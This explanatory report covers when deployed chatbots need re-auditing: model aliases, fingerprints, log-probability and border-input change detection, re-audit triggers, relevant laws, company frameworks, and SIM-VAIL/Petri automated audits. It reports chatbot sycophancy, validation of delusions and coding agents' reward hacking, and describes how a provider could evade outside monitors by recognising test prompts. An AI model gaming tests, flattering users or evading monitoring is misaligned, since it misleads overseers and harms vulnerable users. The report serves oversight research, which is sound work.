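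Aliases make it harder to tell which version was audited. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases over 19 months, so an audit record with that name and no date could describe any of them. Changelogs help only if companies record more than launches in them. Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but only two flag changes relevant to safety, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

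One person did all the scoring. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. The zeros are more reliable than the totals, because Abraham and Bucknall tried to disprove each one by searching current and archived documents. The scorecard measures public disclosure, so a company could keep excellent internal records and still score badly.

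### Ways to prove which model is running

Replicate, a company that hosts models, already offers a stronger link between an audit and the model being served. It identifies every deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available through its API. An auditor who records the hash can later check that the served version is identical to the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that companies could tie an evaluation to a served model if they chose to. This would be harder for a company with a secret model, because outsiders could not compute the hash themselves and a hash of the weights would not cover the filters, system prompt or routing.

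Ristea and Mavroudis propose cryptographic attestation for such cases. The company would run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose hardware can certify which software is running. It would register the weights and configuration at the start, and each reply would carry a signature tied to them. An auditor could check the signature without seeing the weights, and any change to the configuration would produce a different certificate. The scheme would require specialised hardware, a system for managing keys and the company's cooperation. It would fail if the company controlled the whole certification process and wanted to cheat.

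OpenAI has offered something much weaker, a field called system_fingerprint that its API returns with each reply. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the underlying system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values for six model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt, settings and account throughout. The dated GPT-4.1 snapshot returned 163 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in only 8.4% of replies. The most stable snapshot, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, returned 37.

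An auditor can't use a fingerprint that changes this often to judge whether an old finding still applies. OpenAI has not explained exactly what the field measures, so the 163 fingerprints don't necessarily represent that many different behaviors. Many may reflect differences between servers that have no effect a user would notice. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

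### Detecting a change from a single token

Outsiders who can't verify which model is running can still check whether its output has shifted. They can rerun a benchmark, but doing so repeatedly gets expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own method sends the model the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply.

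Before a language model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some APIs return the log probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. A token with a 50% chance has a log probability of −0.69, and one with a 10% chance has −2.30. The method records these numbers and ignores which token the model picked. It can use a prompt unrelated to safety, such as the letter "x", because fine-tuning or compressing a model typically changes all its weights, which shifts the probabilities even for a meaningless prompt.

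The numbers also vary slightly when nothing has changed. Servers process requests in batches, so other people's traffic can affect the calculation, and successive requests may go to different processors. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. They collect the same number of replies in two periods and average each token's log probability within each period. The test statistic, S, is the average size of the differences:

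S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here a₁ is the first token's average in the first period, b₁ is its average in the second, and n is the number of tokens compared. APIs return only the top few tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. In those replies, the method gives it the lowest value listed.

Take four replies from Monday and four from Tuesday, with invented log probabilities for two tokens:

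| Reply | Token A, Monday | Token A, Tuesday | Token B, Monday | Token B, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 |
| Average | −1.0 | −1.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 |

The averages differ by 0.3 for token A and 0.4 for token B, so S is 0.35. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a value that large. If the model has not changed, the "Monday" labels are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often give a similar S. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two labelled groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped give an S of 0.35 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. By the usual 5% standard, the model has changed. With more replies, there are too many divisions to try them all, so a computer tests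 a random sample.

To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They made some by fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, and others by deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

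| Method | Score | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities for "x" | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two scores overlap, so the new method may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions. But it was clearly better at finding the smallest changes, including a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and at GPT-4.1's prices it costs less than a thousandth as much as either alternative. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

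### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, every hour for more than four months in 2025. With 8,760 hourly tests a year, an ordinary 5% threshold would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint, too many to be useful. The researchers compared each set of 24 replies with the previous 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The invented example above, with an S of 0.35, would not have raised an alarm.

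The monitoring flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers, or just under one change per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models. A host can compress these models' weights or alter the software that runs them, even though customers might expect them to be the most stable because the weights are public. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes, although a GPT-4o endpoint hosted by Azure had one.

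No provider confirmed any of the 37. Chauvin and colleagues had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Because the threshold was strict, it is unlikely that many of the 37 were noise, but the monitoring probably missed smaller changes.

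The method works only if the API returns log probabilities. The researchers tried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and 23% returned them.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

For the remaining endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues developed a second method that needs only the text of the reply. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which the model assigns almost equal probability to two possible first tokens.

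Temperature explains why these prompts are so sensitive. A model gives each token a score and divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update puts one ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need more than 100,000 replies to detect the change. At a temperature of 0.001, the same lead makes that token about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so a prompt that used to produce two answers now produces one. A prompt for which one token scores well above the rest is no use at low temperature, because the model gives the same answer before and after a small change.

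Exact ties occur in practice because computers round the scores, though in theory they should almost never happen. Small variations on the server can then change the result. To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found a border input within 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints they tested. They then sample up to five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later checks need only three replies per prompt.

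Three replies to one prompt are weak evidence of whether the model has changed. Even if two tokens are still equally likely, all three replies will agree a quarter of the time, which looks the same as a change. The researchers therefore averaged results over several prompts and, in their field test, counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

The method scored 0.9 on an expanded version of the earlier benchmark, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The closest competitor that also used only the text of the replies scored 0.88 at $67 a year. In the field test, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect from one Mistral model to a larger one. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year at those endpoints' prices.

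These results are less informative about the most advanced chatbots. In a separate search, the researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, but they left out the more expensive models. The search also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token the model produced. Another obstacle is that users can't set Claude Fable 5.1's temperature to zero.

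The border inputs may also stop working after a change, because the new version may no longer rate the two tokens equally. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using the same fixed set of prompts for every model. It also uses statistical methods designed for continuous monitoring, so the monitor can check the evidence as often as needed and stop at any time.

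### Whether GPT-4.1 changed

The hourly monitoring found no changes at OpenAI, but Facchini found a different pattern of bias in the GPT-4.1 snapshot after a year. Both results can be right because the monitoring ended in December 2025, so it could have covered only about the first three months between Facchini's two audits.

The two studies also differed in what changes they could detect. The monitoring compared each day with the day before and reported only large jumps, so a model could have changed gradually for months without being flagged. Facchini compared two dates a year apart, with thousands of replies on each, and could detect much smaller differences. A shift in how the model weighs a founder's university might also barely affect its response to the letter "x".

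Ristea and Mavroudis's fingerprints date from between the end of the monitoring and Facchini's second audit. They suggest that OpenAI was serving the GPT-4.1 snapshot from many configurations, so a change in how it was served could plausibly explain Facchini's result. But nobody has shown that any of those configurations treated founders differently.

If Facchini had also saved GPT-4.1's log probabilities for the unrelated prompt "x" on the day of the first audit, comparing them with the log probabilities a year later could have shown whether the model's output on that prompt had shifted. A few dozen of these requests cost less than a cent. Auditors should record log probabilities wherever the API returns them, and save a few border inputs where it does not.

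### What an alarm can miss

An alarm shows that a model's output has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. On one endpoint hosted by the company Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens. A harmless change of processor could set off the same alarm as fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals. The researchers argue that companies should disclose any systematic change, because even a harmless one can make research harder to reproduce. They recommend their method as a cheap first check to help auditors decide when to investigate further.

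The greater safety concern is that a harmful change may not raise an alarm. A filter that screens for dangerous topics is often separate from the model, so a company could weaken it without affecting the response to "x". Monitoring a particular behaviour can catch some of these changes. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, which tracks what models refuse to discuss across more than 400 social issues. It covers GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, as well as OpenAI's moderation service, which is itself a filter.

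The behavioural test shows what has changed, but it needs full replies to hundreds of prompts. An auditor could run the one-token check every hour and the behavioural test less often. The behavioural test should still run on schedule when the one-token check has raised no alarm, because that check can't detect every change that matters.

Businesses that build chatbots on another company's model can also test an update before they adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update if it doesn't meet set safety or performance standards. A gate works only if the business can stay on the old version while it tests the new one. If the model is updated without notice, customers may already be using the new version before anyone tests it.

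A company could also deliberately evade outside monitoring by recognising the test prompts and giving them the old answers while changing everything else. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts so that other people can repeat the check, while keeping the rest secret and replacing them regularly. If the answers changed only for the secret prompts, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the company had adapted to the test. The auditor would also have to make the secret prompts look like ordinary traffic and send them from different accounts and locations. Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to a company's reputation would deter most cheating.

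Even without evasion, a monitor using a single account may not see what other users see. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic affected few requests at first and tended to affect the same users repeatedly, so such a monitor would probably have missed it.

The largest gap is that monitoring the API can miss changes to the consumer app. During the three Grok failures of 2025, an outsider sending "x" to xAI's API would probably have seen nothing unusual, because the API does not include the instructions given to the chatbot on X. xAI could have detected the changes by running the same check on the chatbot itself, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that companies add it to their internal tests. Outsiders can't do this, because consumer apps generally don't show log probabilities or let users set the temperature. They can ask the app the same questions every day, as Vasilyev did, but that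 is slower and less sensitive. An alarm on the API also doesn't establish that the chatbot has changed, since none of the seven companies discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using.

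## Deciding when a new audit is due

Auditors can't run a full audit every time an alarm goes off, so they need a rule for when to repeat one. A fixed interval makes a re-audit due after a set time, whatever has happened to the product. An event rule makes it due after a specified event, such as a new release or a safety incident. With a mixed schedule, auditors split the audit into separate claims and recheck each one about as often as it is likely to change.

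### Fixed intervals

Annual audits are standard practice in many industries. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), internal auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years. The paper is about audit teams inside the companies that build the most advanced models, but most of its points about timing apply to outside auditors too.

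Besides being predictable, audits at fixed intervals can catch risks that grow while the product stays the same. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, so an earlier finding that a model resists jailbreaks becomes less reliable even if the company changes nothing. The way people misuse a model can also change quickly. In August 2025, as Gomez and colleagues recount, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it described a state-sponsored campaign carried out mostly by AI.

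An annual audit of a chatbot can become outdated long before the next one. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days, or about three between annual audits. Quarterly audits would help, but they are rare even in high-risk industries. Each one takes weeks of preparation, interviews and reporting, and the auditors' questions are often answered by safety staff who would otherwise be fixing problems. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a serious incident.

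Even a quarterly audit would probably have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o and the update that led Grok to praise Hitler, because each was fully live for a few days at most.

### Audits after specified events

An event rule focuses the auditors' effort on times when something has changed. Gomez and colleagues suggest unscheduled reviews after events such as the discovery of a new kind of jailbreak, a drift in what the model refuses, or a release without the required safety approvals. Such a focused review takes six to eight weeks. It can establish why a safeguard failed, but a short-lived fault will usually be gone before the auditors finish.

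Defining the event is harder, because many changes don't come with a new model name. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material" change with three triggers, which are meant to cover these changes too. Each trigger creates its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a dangerous ability the system did not have before | Evaluate the system again in full |
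| Drift | A large enough shift in the answers to a big, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | An edit to the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools, tokenizer or amount of computation per answer | Log and disclose the edit within a fixed period |

Only the capability trigger makes a re-audit due, so a company could correct a typo in its system prompt without paying for a full evaluation. But a small edit can do a lot of damage, as the one behind Grok's "white genocide" episode showed. Under this proposal, that edit would have required a disclosure, but a full evaluation would have been due only if someone had also run the benchmarks or safety questions and found a large enough change.

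The capability trigger is also partly circular, because the company has to repeat some of the audit to find out whether it must repeat the rest. One solution is to let the cheap signals start the more expensive tests. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, describe a set of automated compliance checks that works this way. It monitors five signals:

- a shift in the system's answers over the past 24 hours
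- a change in the documents it searches
- an edit to its prompt templates
- a change to its adapters, small add-ons that companies use to fine-tune a model
- a new ability that turns up in monthly tests

The mildest signals start automated tests within four hours. More serious ones also require a person to review the risks within 48 hours, and a new ability requires a full reassessment.

Abraham and Bucknall leave open which behaviours should count and how large a shift should trigger a new audit. They also acknowledge that a company could keep its chatbot's scores steady on the reference questions while its answers to other questions get worse, which is another reason to rotate the questions and keep some of them secret.

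Outsiders may be barred from running the tests. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere prohibits it outright, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for people who test in good faith for research or oversight. Without it, the companies might be the only ones measuring whether their products have triggered a new audit.

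### Different intervals for different claims

The claims in an audit report usually go out of date at different speeds. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some of a report's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose checking each claim at a pace that matches how quickly the thing it describes changes.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as governance, safety culture and security, in depth once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, including the API's behaviour, the system's configuration and how people use it. For example, a claim that two employees must approve every prompt edit might need checking once a year, while a claim about how often the chatbot refuses dangerous requests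 would need constant monitoring. The schedule would also depend on how serious the risk is and how much confidence people need in the result.

They combine this schedule with "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the model reaches users, and define in advance what counts as a material change. If one occurred, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. Companies would tell auditors about planned changes, and a lead auditor would combine the evidence from the different checks.

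A live certificate, unlike an ordinary audit report, would automatically become invalid after a material change, which would give the company a reason to have the change reviewed. Other industries already have similar rules. Organisations with an information-security certificate must maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation organisation that no longer meets its requirements must apply for an amended certificate.

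Gomez and colleagues similarly expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, findings about governance slowest, and findings about the systems around the model, such as logging and access controls, somewhere in between. Unfortunately, they rank cost in the same order, with tests of the model the most expensive. Testing a model takes scarce specialists and can hold up a release, while a governance review relies mainly on documents and interviews. A company with a limited budget may therefore be tempted to keep its governance reviews up to date and let the tests of the model lapse.

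Gomez and colleagues illustrate the danger with Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

Continuous monitoring takes less staff time because software collects the evidence, but Gomez and colleagues consider it the least mature and most technically demanding option. Someone also has to check the monitoring software. Live certification is also difficult because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, companies update AI systems far more often than most regulated products, and experts have not agreed on how large a change should require recertification. If every prompt edit suspended the certificate, a chatbot whose prompt changed weekly would hardly ever have a valid one. But if only a new model did, a certificate for Grok would have stayed valid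 through all three of its failures in 2025.

### A chatbot whose documents changed

Paul and Nandy tried their checks on a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field. It handled 12,000 queries a day by searching 84,000 documents and passing the relevant ones to a language model with 8 billion parameters. A filter was meant to block prohibited advice. The company audited the chatbot by hand every quarter.

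Between audits, the company kept rebuilding the document store without reassessing the chatbot. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised its hallucination rate (the share of answers containing false or invented information) from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. If users' questions resembled the test questions, the chatbot was giving about 470 more such answers a day. The rules would have triggered a new audit at different times.

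| Rule | When it would have responded | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | Up to a year after the first rebuild | The higher error rate, if the audit tested for it |
| Quarterly audit | Up to 13 weeks after the first rebuild | The higher error rate, if the audit tested for it |
| "Substantial modification" under the EU AI Act | Possibly never | Nothing |
| Capability trigger | Probably at the second or third rebuild, if the benchmarks included similar questions | That the answers had become less accurate |
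| Drift trigger | Once the answers to its fixed prompts had changed enough | That the answers were different |
| Component trigger | At the first rebuild | That the documents were different |
| Live certification | At the first rebuild, if the certificate covered the document store | That the certificate needed a review |

Paul and Nandy's software did flag the first rebuild by comparing a hash of the documents with one saved at the last assessment. Like the one-token check, this comparison can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. According to the paper, the store is rebuilt weekly, so the check could have raised an alarm every week. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms unless each one started a test that could find the fault. The framework's robustness tests consist of attacks such as jailbreaks, so the company would have needed to add the 500 questions.

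Those questions would have been slower to reveal a problem. Paul and Nandy don't report the error rate after each rebuild, but if each one raised it by the same amount, the first would have added six or seven errors in 500 answers, which could easily be chance. By the third, the total increase would have been about 20 errors, which is unlikely to be chance. It is therefore better to use the hash to decide when to test, and then use the questions to decide whether the change did any harm. A larger set of questions would have revealed the problem sooner.

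Live certification would have helped only if the auditors had included the document store in its conditions, and the document store isn't among the examples Brundage and colleagues give. Testing the language model alone would have missed the fault, because it was in the documents.

The company already had some of the information it needed to decide when to audit again. It had edited its prompt templates three times in eight weeks and saved each edit in version control, but it had no rule requiring a review after an edit. Experts who audited the chatbot by hand found the same problems as the software, so a scheduled audit can eventually catch this kind of fault. However, the case involves one unnamed company, and the people who built the software also evaluated it.

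### What starts a new assessment in law

Laws on AI audits use both clocks and events, and they differ in what they require someone to examine.

| Law | What starts a new assessment | What the assessment covers |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A year has passed since the last audit | The hiring tool |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "substantial modification" | The AI system |
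| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models | "Material" or similar changes, mostly undefined | The model and the company's risk management |
| California's SB 1119, risk assessment | A new or substantially modified chatbot | The chatbot |
| California's SB 1119, audit | Two years have passed, or a substantial modification increases the risk to children | The company's controls and procedures for the chatbot |
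| Illinois's SB 315, audit | A year has passed, starting in 2028 | The company's compliance and internal controls |
| Illinois's SB 315, transparency report | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The model |

Local Law 144, the New York hiring law behind Facchini's year-long comparison of language models, applies to a chatbot only if an employer uses it to help choose whom to hire or promote. Its annual audit requirement is simple to enforce, but Facchini found that a model can become unavailable before the year is up.

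The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness, must manage its risks continuously. The system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, only after a substantial modification. Paul and Nandy point out that prompt edits, rebuilt document stores and some kinds of fine-tuning can all change a system's behaviour without clearly counting as substantial modifications. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a method for continuous auditing, but the method has no triggers specific to language models and is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

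For general-purpose models, the European Commission suggests judging whether a modification is substantial by how much computing power went into it. Abraham and Bucknall note that this works mainly for fine-tuning. A company can rewrite a system prompt or loosen a filter with almost no computing power. The code of practice for these models adds monitoring and reporting duties. According to Gomez and colleagues, it also requires companies to put someone in charge of checking that they manage the most serious risks adequately. None of this makes clear whether a new system prompt calls for a new evaluation.

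California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, deals most directly with chatbots, covering children's use of companion chatbots. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies from July 2027 to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's "functionality or performance". Earlier drafts, which CalMatters has preserved, required a risk assessment every year. The final law dropped that requirement, so a chatbot needs a second risk assessment only if it is substantially modified.

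The law requires a company to have its first audit by January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and then another every two years. The company also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification that its own risk assessment has found to be riskier for children. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor examines the company's policies and controls, including its records of how it tested its safeguards, but the law doesn't explicitly require the auditor to test the chatbot.

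Illinois's SB 315 is further removed from everyday chatbot use. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each year, an independent auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. California and New York have similar laws for the largest developers, and DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audit as the main difference.

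An auditor in Illinois could therefore give a clean report to a developer whose chatbot was flattering users or validating their delusions, as long as the developer had followed its procedures for catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, but that report summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks too. Of the laws in the table, only SB 1119 requires an assessment of the ordinary harms that a companion chatbot might do to a child.

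### What companies promise to re-test

The largest AI companies publish their own rules for re-testing in safety frameworks, which explain how a company will look for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria, including how often the company promises to repeat its tests.

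Anthropic received full marks for its rules on when to re-test. It was the only company to require new tests both after a fixed time and after a set increase in computing power, so OpenAI and Google had at most one of these requirements. Naver, a South Korean company, came close by promising to re-test every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to account for improvements made after the initial training. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

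The three best-known companies also made different promises about checking their safeguards, the protections around a model:

- **Anthropic** promised to decide in advance what evidence would show that a model under its stricter protections was operating within acceptable risk. It would then review the model's performance "on a reasonable cadence".
- **Google** wrote that it might update its safeguards if monitoring after release showed a need, but it didn't commit to testing them periodically.
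- **OpenAI** promised regular outside assessments of its protections against theft. It would bring in outsiders to test its safeguards against misuse only if it considered this necessary and good testers were available.

Stelling and colleagues published this comparison in December 2025, and companies may have revised their frameworks since. Some earlier revisions weakened a company's commitments without a clear explanation. The scores also measure written commitments, and a company could test more or less often than its framework requires.

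These rules would do little to catch the failures that chatbot users experienced in 2025. A much larger model would cross a limit based on computing power, but a new system prompt or a weaker filter would not. Most of the frameworks also include little monitoring of changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this measure.

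### Who decides what is material

A common objection to rules based on "material change" is that they let the provider decide whether its own change matters. Under SB 1119, for example, the company decides whether an update is substantial. If it is, the company assesses the risk, and an early audit is due only if it finds that the risk has increased. No outsider is involved until the company has reached both conclusions, each of which creates work and expense for it.

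A company can honestly misjudge whether an update calls for a new audit. If a rule had required OpenAI to say whether the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was material or increased the risk to users, the company could have sincerely answered no, because none of its evaluations tracked sycophancy.

SB 1119 would have made that answer harder to defend. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery" with children, so a company assessing a similar update would have a reason to test for flattery. A specific list of harms can narrow the provider's discretion, but only for the harms lawmakers included.

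Providers can reasonably argue for keeping some of this discretion, since only they know about every change before release, and sending every edit to an outside auditor would be unworkable. Their decisions can also have legal consequences. SB 1119 requires companies to document their risk assessments, and prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. But prosecutors first need a reason to investigate, and they may not have one if a provider doesn't announce an update.

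Companies could also set a numerical limit before they know how an update will perform. Paul and Nandy do this for robustness, measured as the share of attacks that a system resists:

minimum score = the higher of (the floor) and (the documented score − the allowed drop)

Suppose a company's documentation claims that its chatbot resists 95% of a set of attacks, and the company allows a drop of 3 percentage points. An updated version would have to resist at least 92%, or more if a published benchmark or standard set a higher floor. An update that scored 91% would fail, and the company couldn't dismiss the drop as immaterial. The company still chooses the allowed drop, but it has to justify the number and record it so that an auditor can challenge it. Live certification would apply the same idea more broadly by defining a material change in the certificate before one occurred.

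The objection is therefore most convincing when a provider applies a vague term to a change that nobody else knows about. Requiring the provider to log every component edit would make this harder, since it would have to disclose even the edits it considered trivial. A dishonest provider could leave edits out of the log, but outside change detection would offer a partial check. If a monitor detected a change on a day with no log entries, auditors could ask the provider to explain the discrepancy.

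A fixed interval is still useful as a backstop, because it doesn't depend on the provider admitting anything. Complaints could serve the same purpose much sooner, since users discovered most of the faults described earlier. SB 1119 requires companies to let the public report incidents involving risks to children, and California's attorney general must set up a separate complaints system by 2028. But under the law, no number of complaints triggers a new audit.

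## Running the same audit again and comparing the results

Auditors need to repeat the first audit closely enough that any difference in the results comes from the chatbot, not the test. SIM-VAIL, an automated audit of how chatbots respond to people with mental-health problems, is a useful example because its creators have published the code, prompts and transcripts. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used it to test nine models from five companies.

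### How SIM-VAIL works

Each conversation involves three language models: the chatbot under test, an auditor (Claude Sonnet 4.5) that plays the user, and a judge (Claude Opus 4.5) that scores the finished conversation. Petri, the open-source auditing tool, connects them.

The auditor plays 30 users, each with one of five psychological vulnerabilities and one of six things they want from the chatbot. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The user may want the chatbot to confirm a harmful belief, approve a risky plan, give reassurance that makes it easier to avoid a fear, become a main source of emotional support, agree that the symptoms are nothing serious, or treat them as admirable. In one profile, a user with paranoid psychosis trusts almost nobody except the chatbot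 and tries to form a secret alliance with it.

The auditor tries to provoke a failure, but its instructions forbid it from asking directly for help with self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ends when the auditor decides that the chatbot has failed in a clinically relevant way, or after ten exchanges. The researchers ran every profile three times on every model, which produced 90 conversations per model and 810 in total. Because the auditor seeks out failures, the results don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter them.

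The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions. Three psychiatrists identified 13 of these as relevant to mental health, including failure to respond properly to self-harm, reinforcement of false beliefs, encouragement of dependence and inappropriate medical advice. The main score rates "concerning behavior" from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

To check the automated scores, 27 doctors rated 375 single exchanges for the same kind of concern. Their ratings correlated with the automated ones at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. Two doctors who rated the same exchange agreed slightly less, at 0.41. The automated judge was about as reliable as another doctor, but neither was very reliable on a single exchange. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual exchanges in this check, while Opus 4.5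 was the judge for the main results.

For comparison, one psychiatrist, Weilnhammer, scored a third of the conversations as a whole. The intraclass correlation, a stricter measure that also penalises differences in the level of the scores, was 0.73. That is good agreement, but Weilnhammer had helped design the audit.

### The results by version

Of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, but Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3. The nine models included only three pairs of successive versions: Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Grok 3 and 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro belong to the same generation.

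An average over 30 profiles also depends on which profiles the auditors chose. Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew out the most concerning behaviour and those with OCD the least, so a re-audit with more OCD profiles would make an unchanged chatbot look safer. The rule for ending a conversation affects the score too. When Weilnhammer and colleagues extended the conversations that had stopped early to ten exchanges, the average score rose by 0.23 points.

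The result also depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. On Anthropic's own automated audit, Claude Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5, so the update would be a small safety regression for a customer moving from Opus 5 and an improvement for one moving from Mythos 5.

### When the test changes instead of the chatbot

As a check, Weilnhammer and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 as both auditor and judge. Claude's score rose from 1.02 to 1.90. If the second audit had come a year after the first, the researchers could easily have reported a safety regression, although only the test had changed.

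The researchers ran this check to find out whether Sonnet 4.5 had come first only because Claude models did the auditing and judging. They concluded that it had not, since its score of 1.90 with GPT-5 in both roles is still well below GPT-5's 3.02. But GPT-5's score came from the Claude auditor and judge, so the two scores are from different tests. The check also replaced both models at once, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 provoked worse behaviour as the auditor or scored the same behaviour more harshly as the judge.

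*Audit tools of the trade*, published in October 2026, separates the two by changing the auditor while keeping the same panel of three judges. It used Petri to audit coding agents for sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user) and reward hacking (using unintended workarounds on an impossible coding task). Each average comes from 20 audits, scored from 1 to 10.

| Model under test | Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
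|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Reward hacking | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Reward hacking | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Grok 4.5 | Sycophancy | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sycophancy | 5.70 | 7.40 |

Replacing the auditor model nearly tripled Grok 4.5's score for reward hacking but lowered its score for sycophancy. Researchers therefore can't correct for a new auditor model by adding the same amount to every score or subtracting it.

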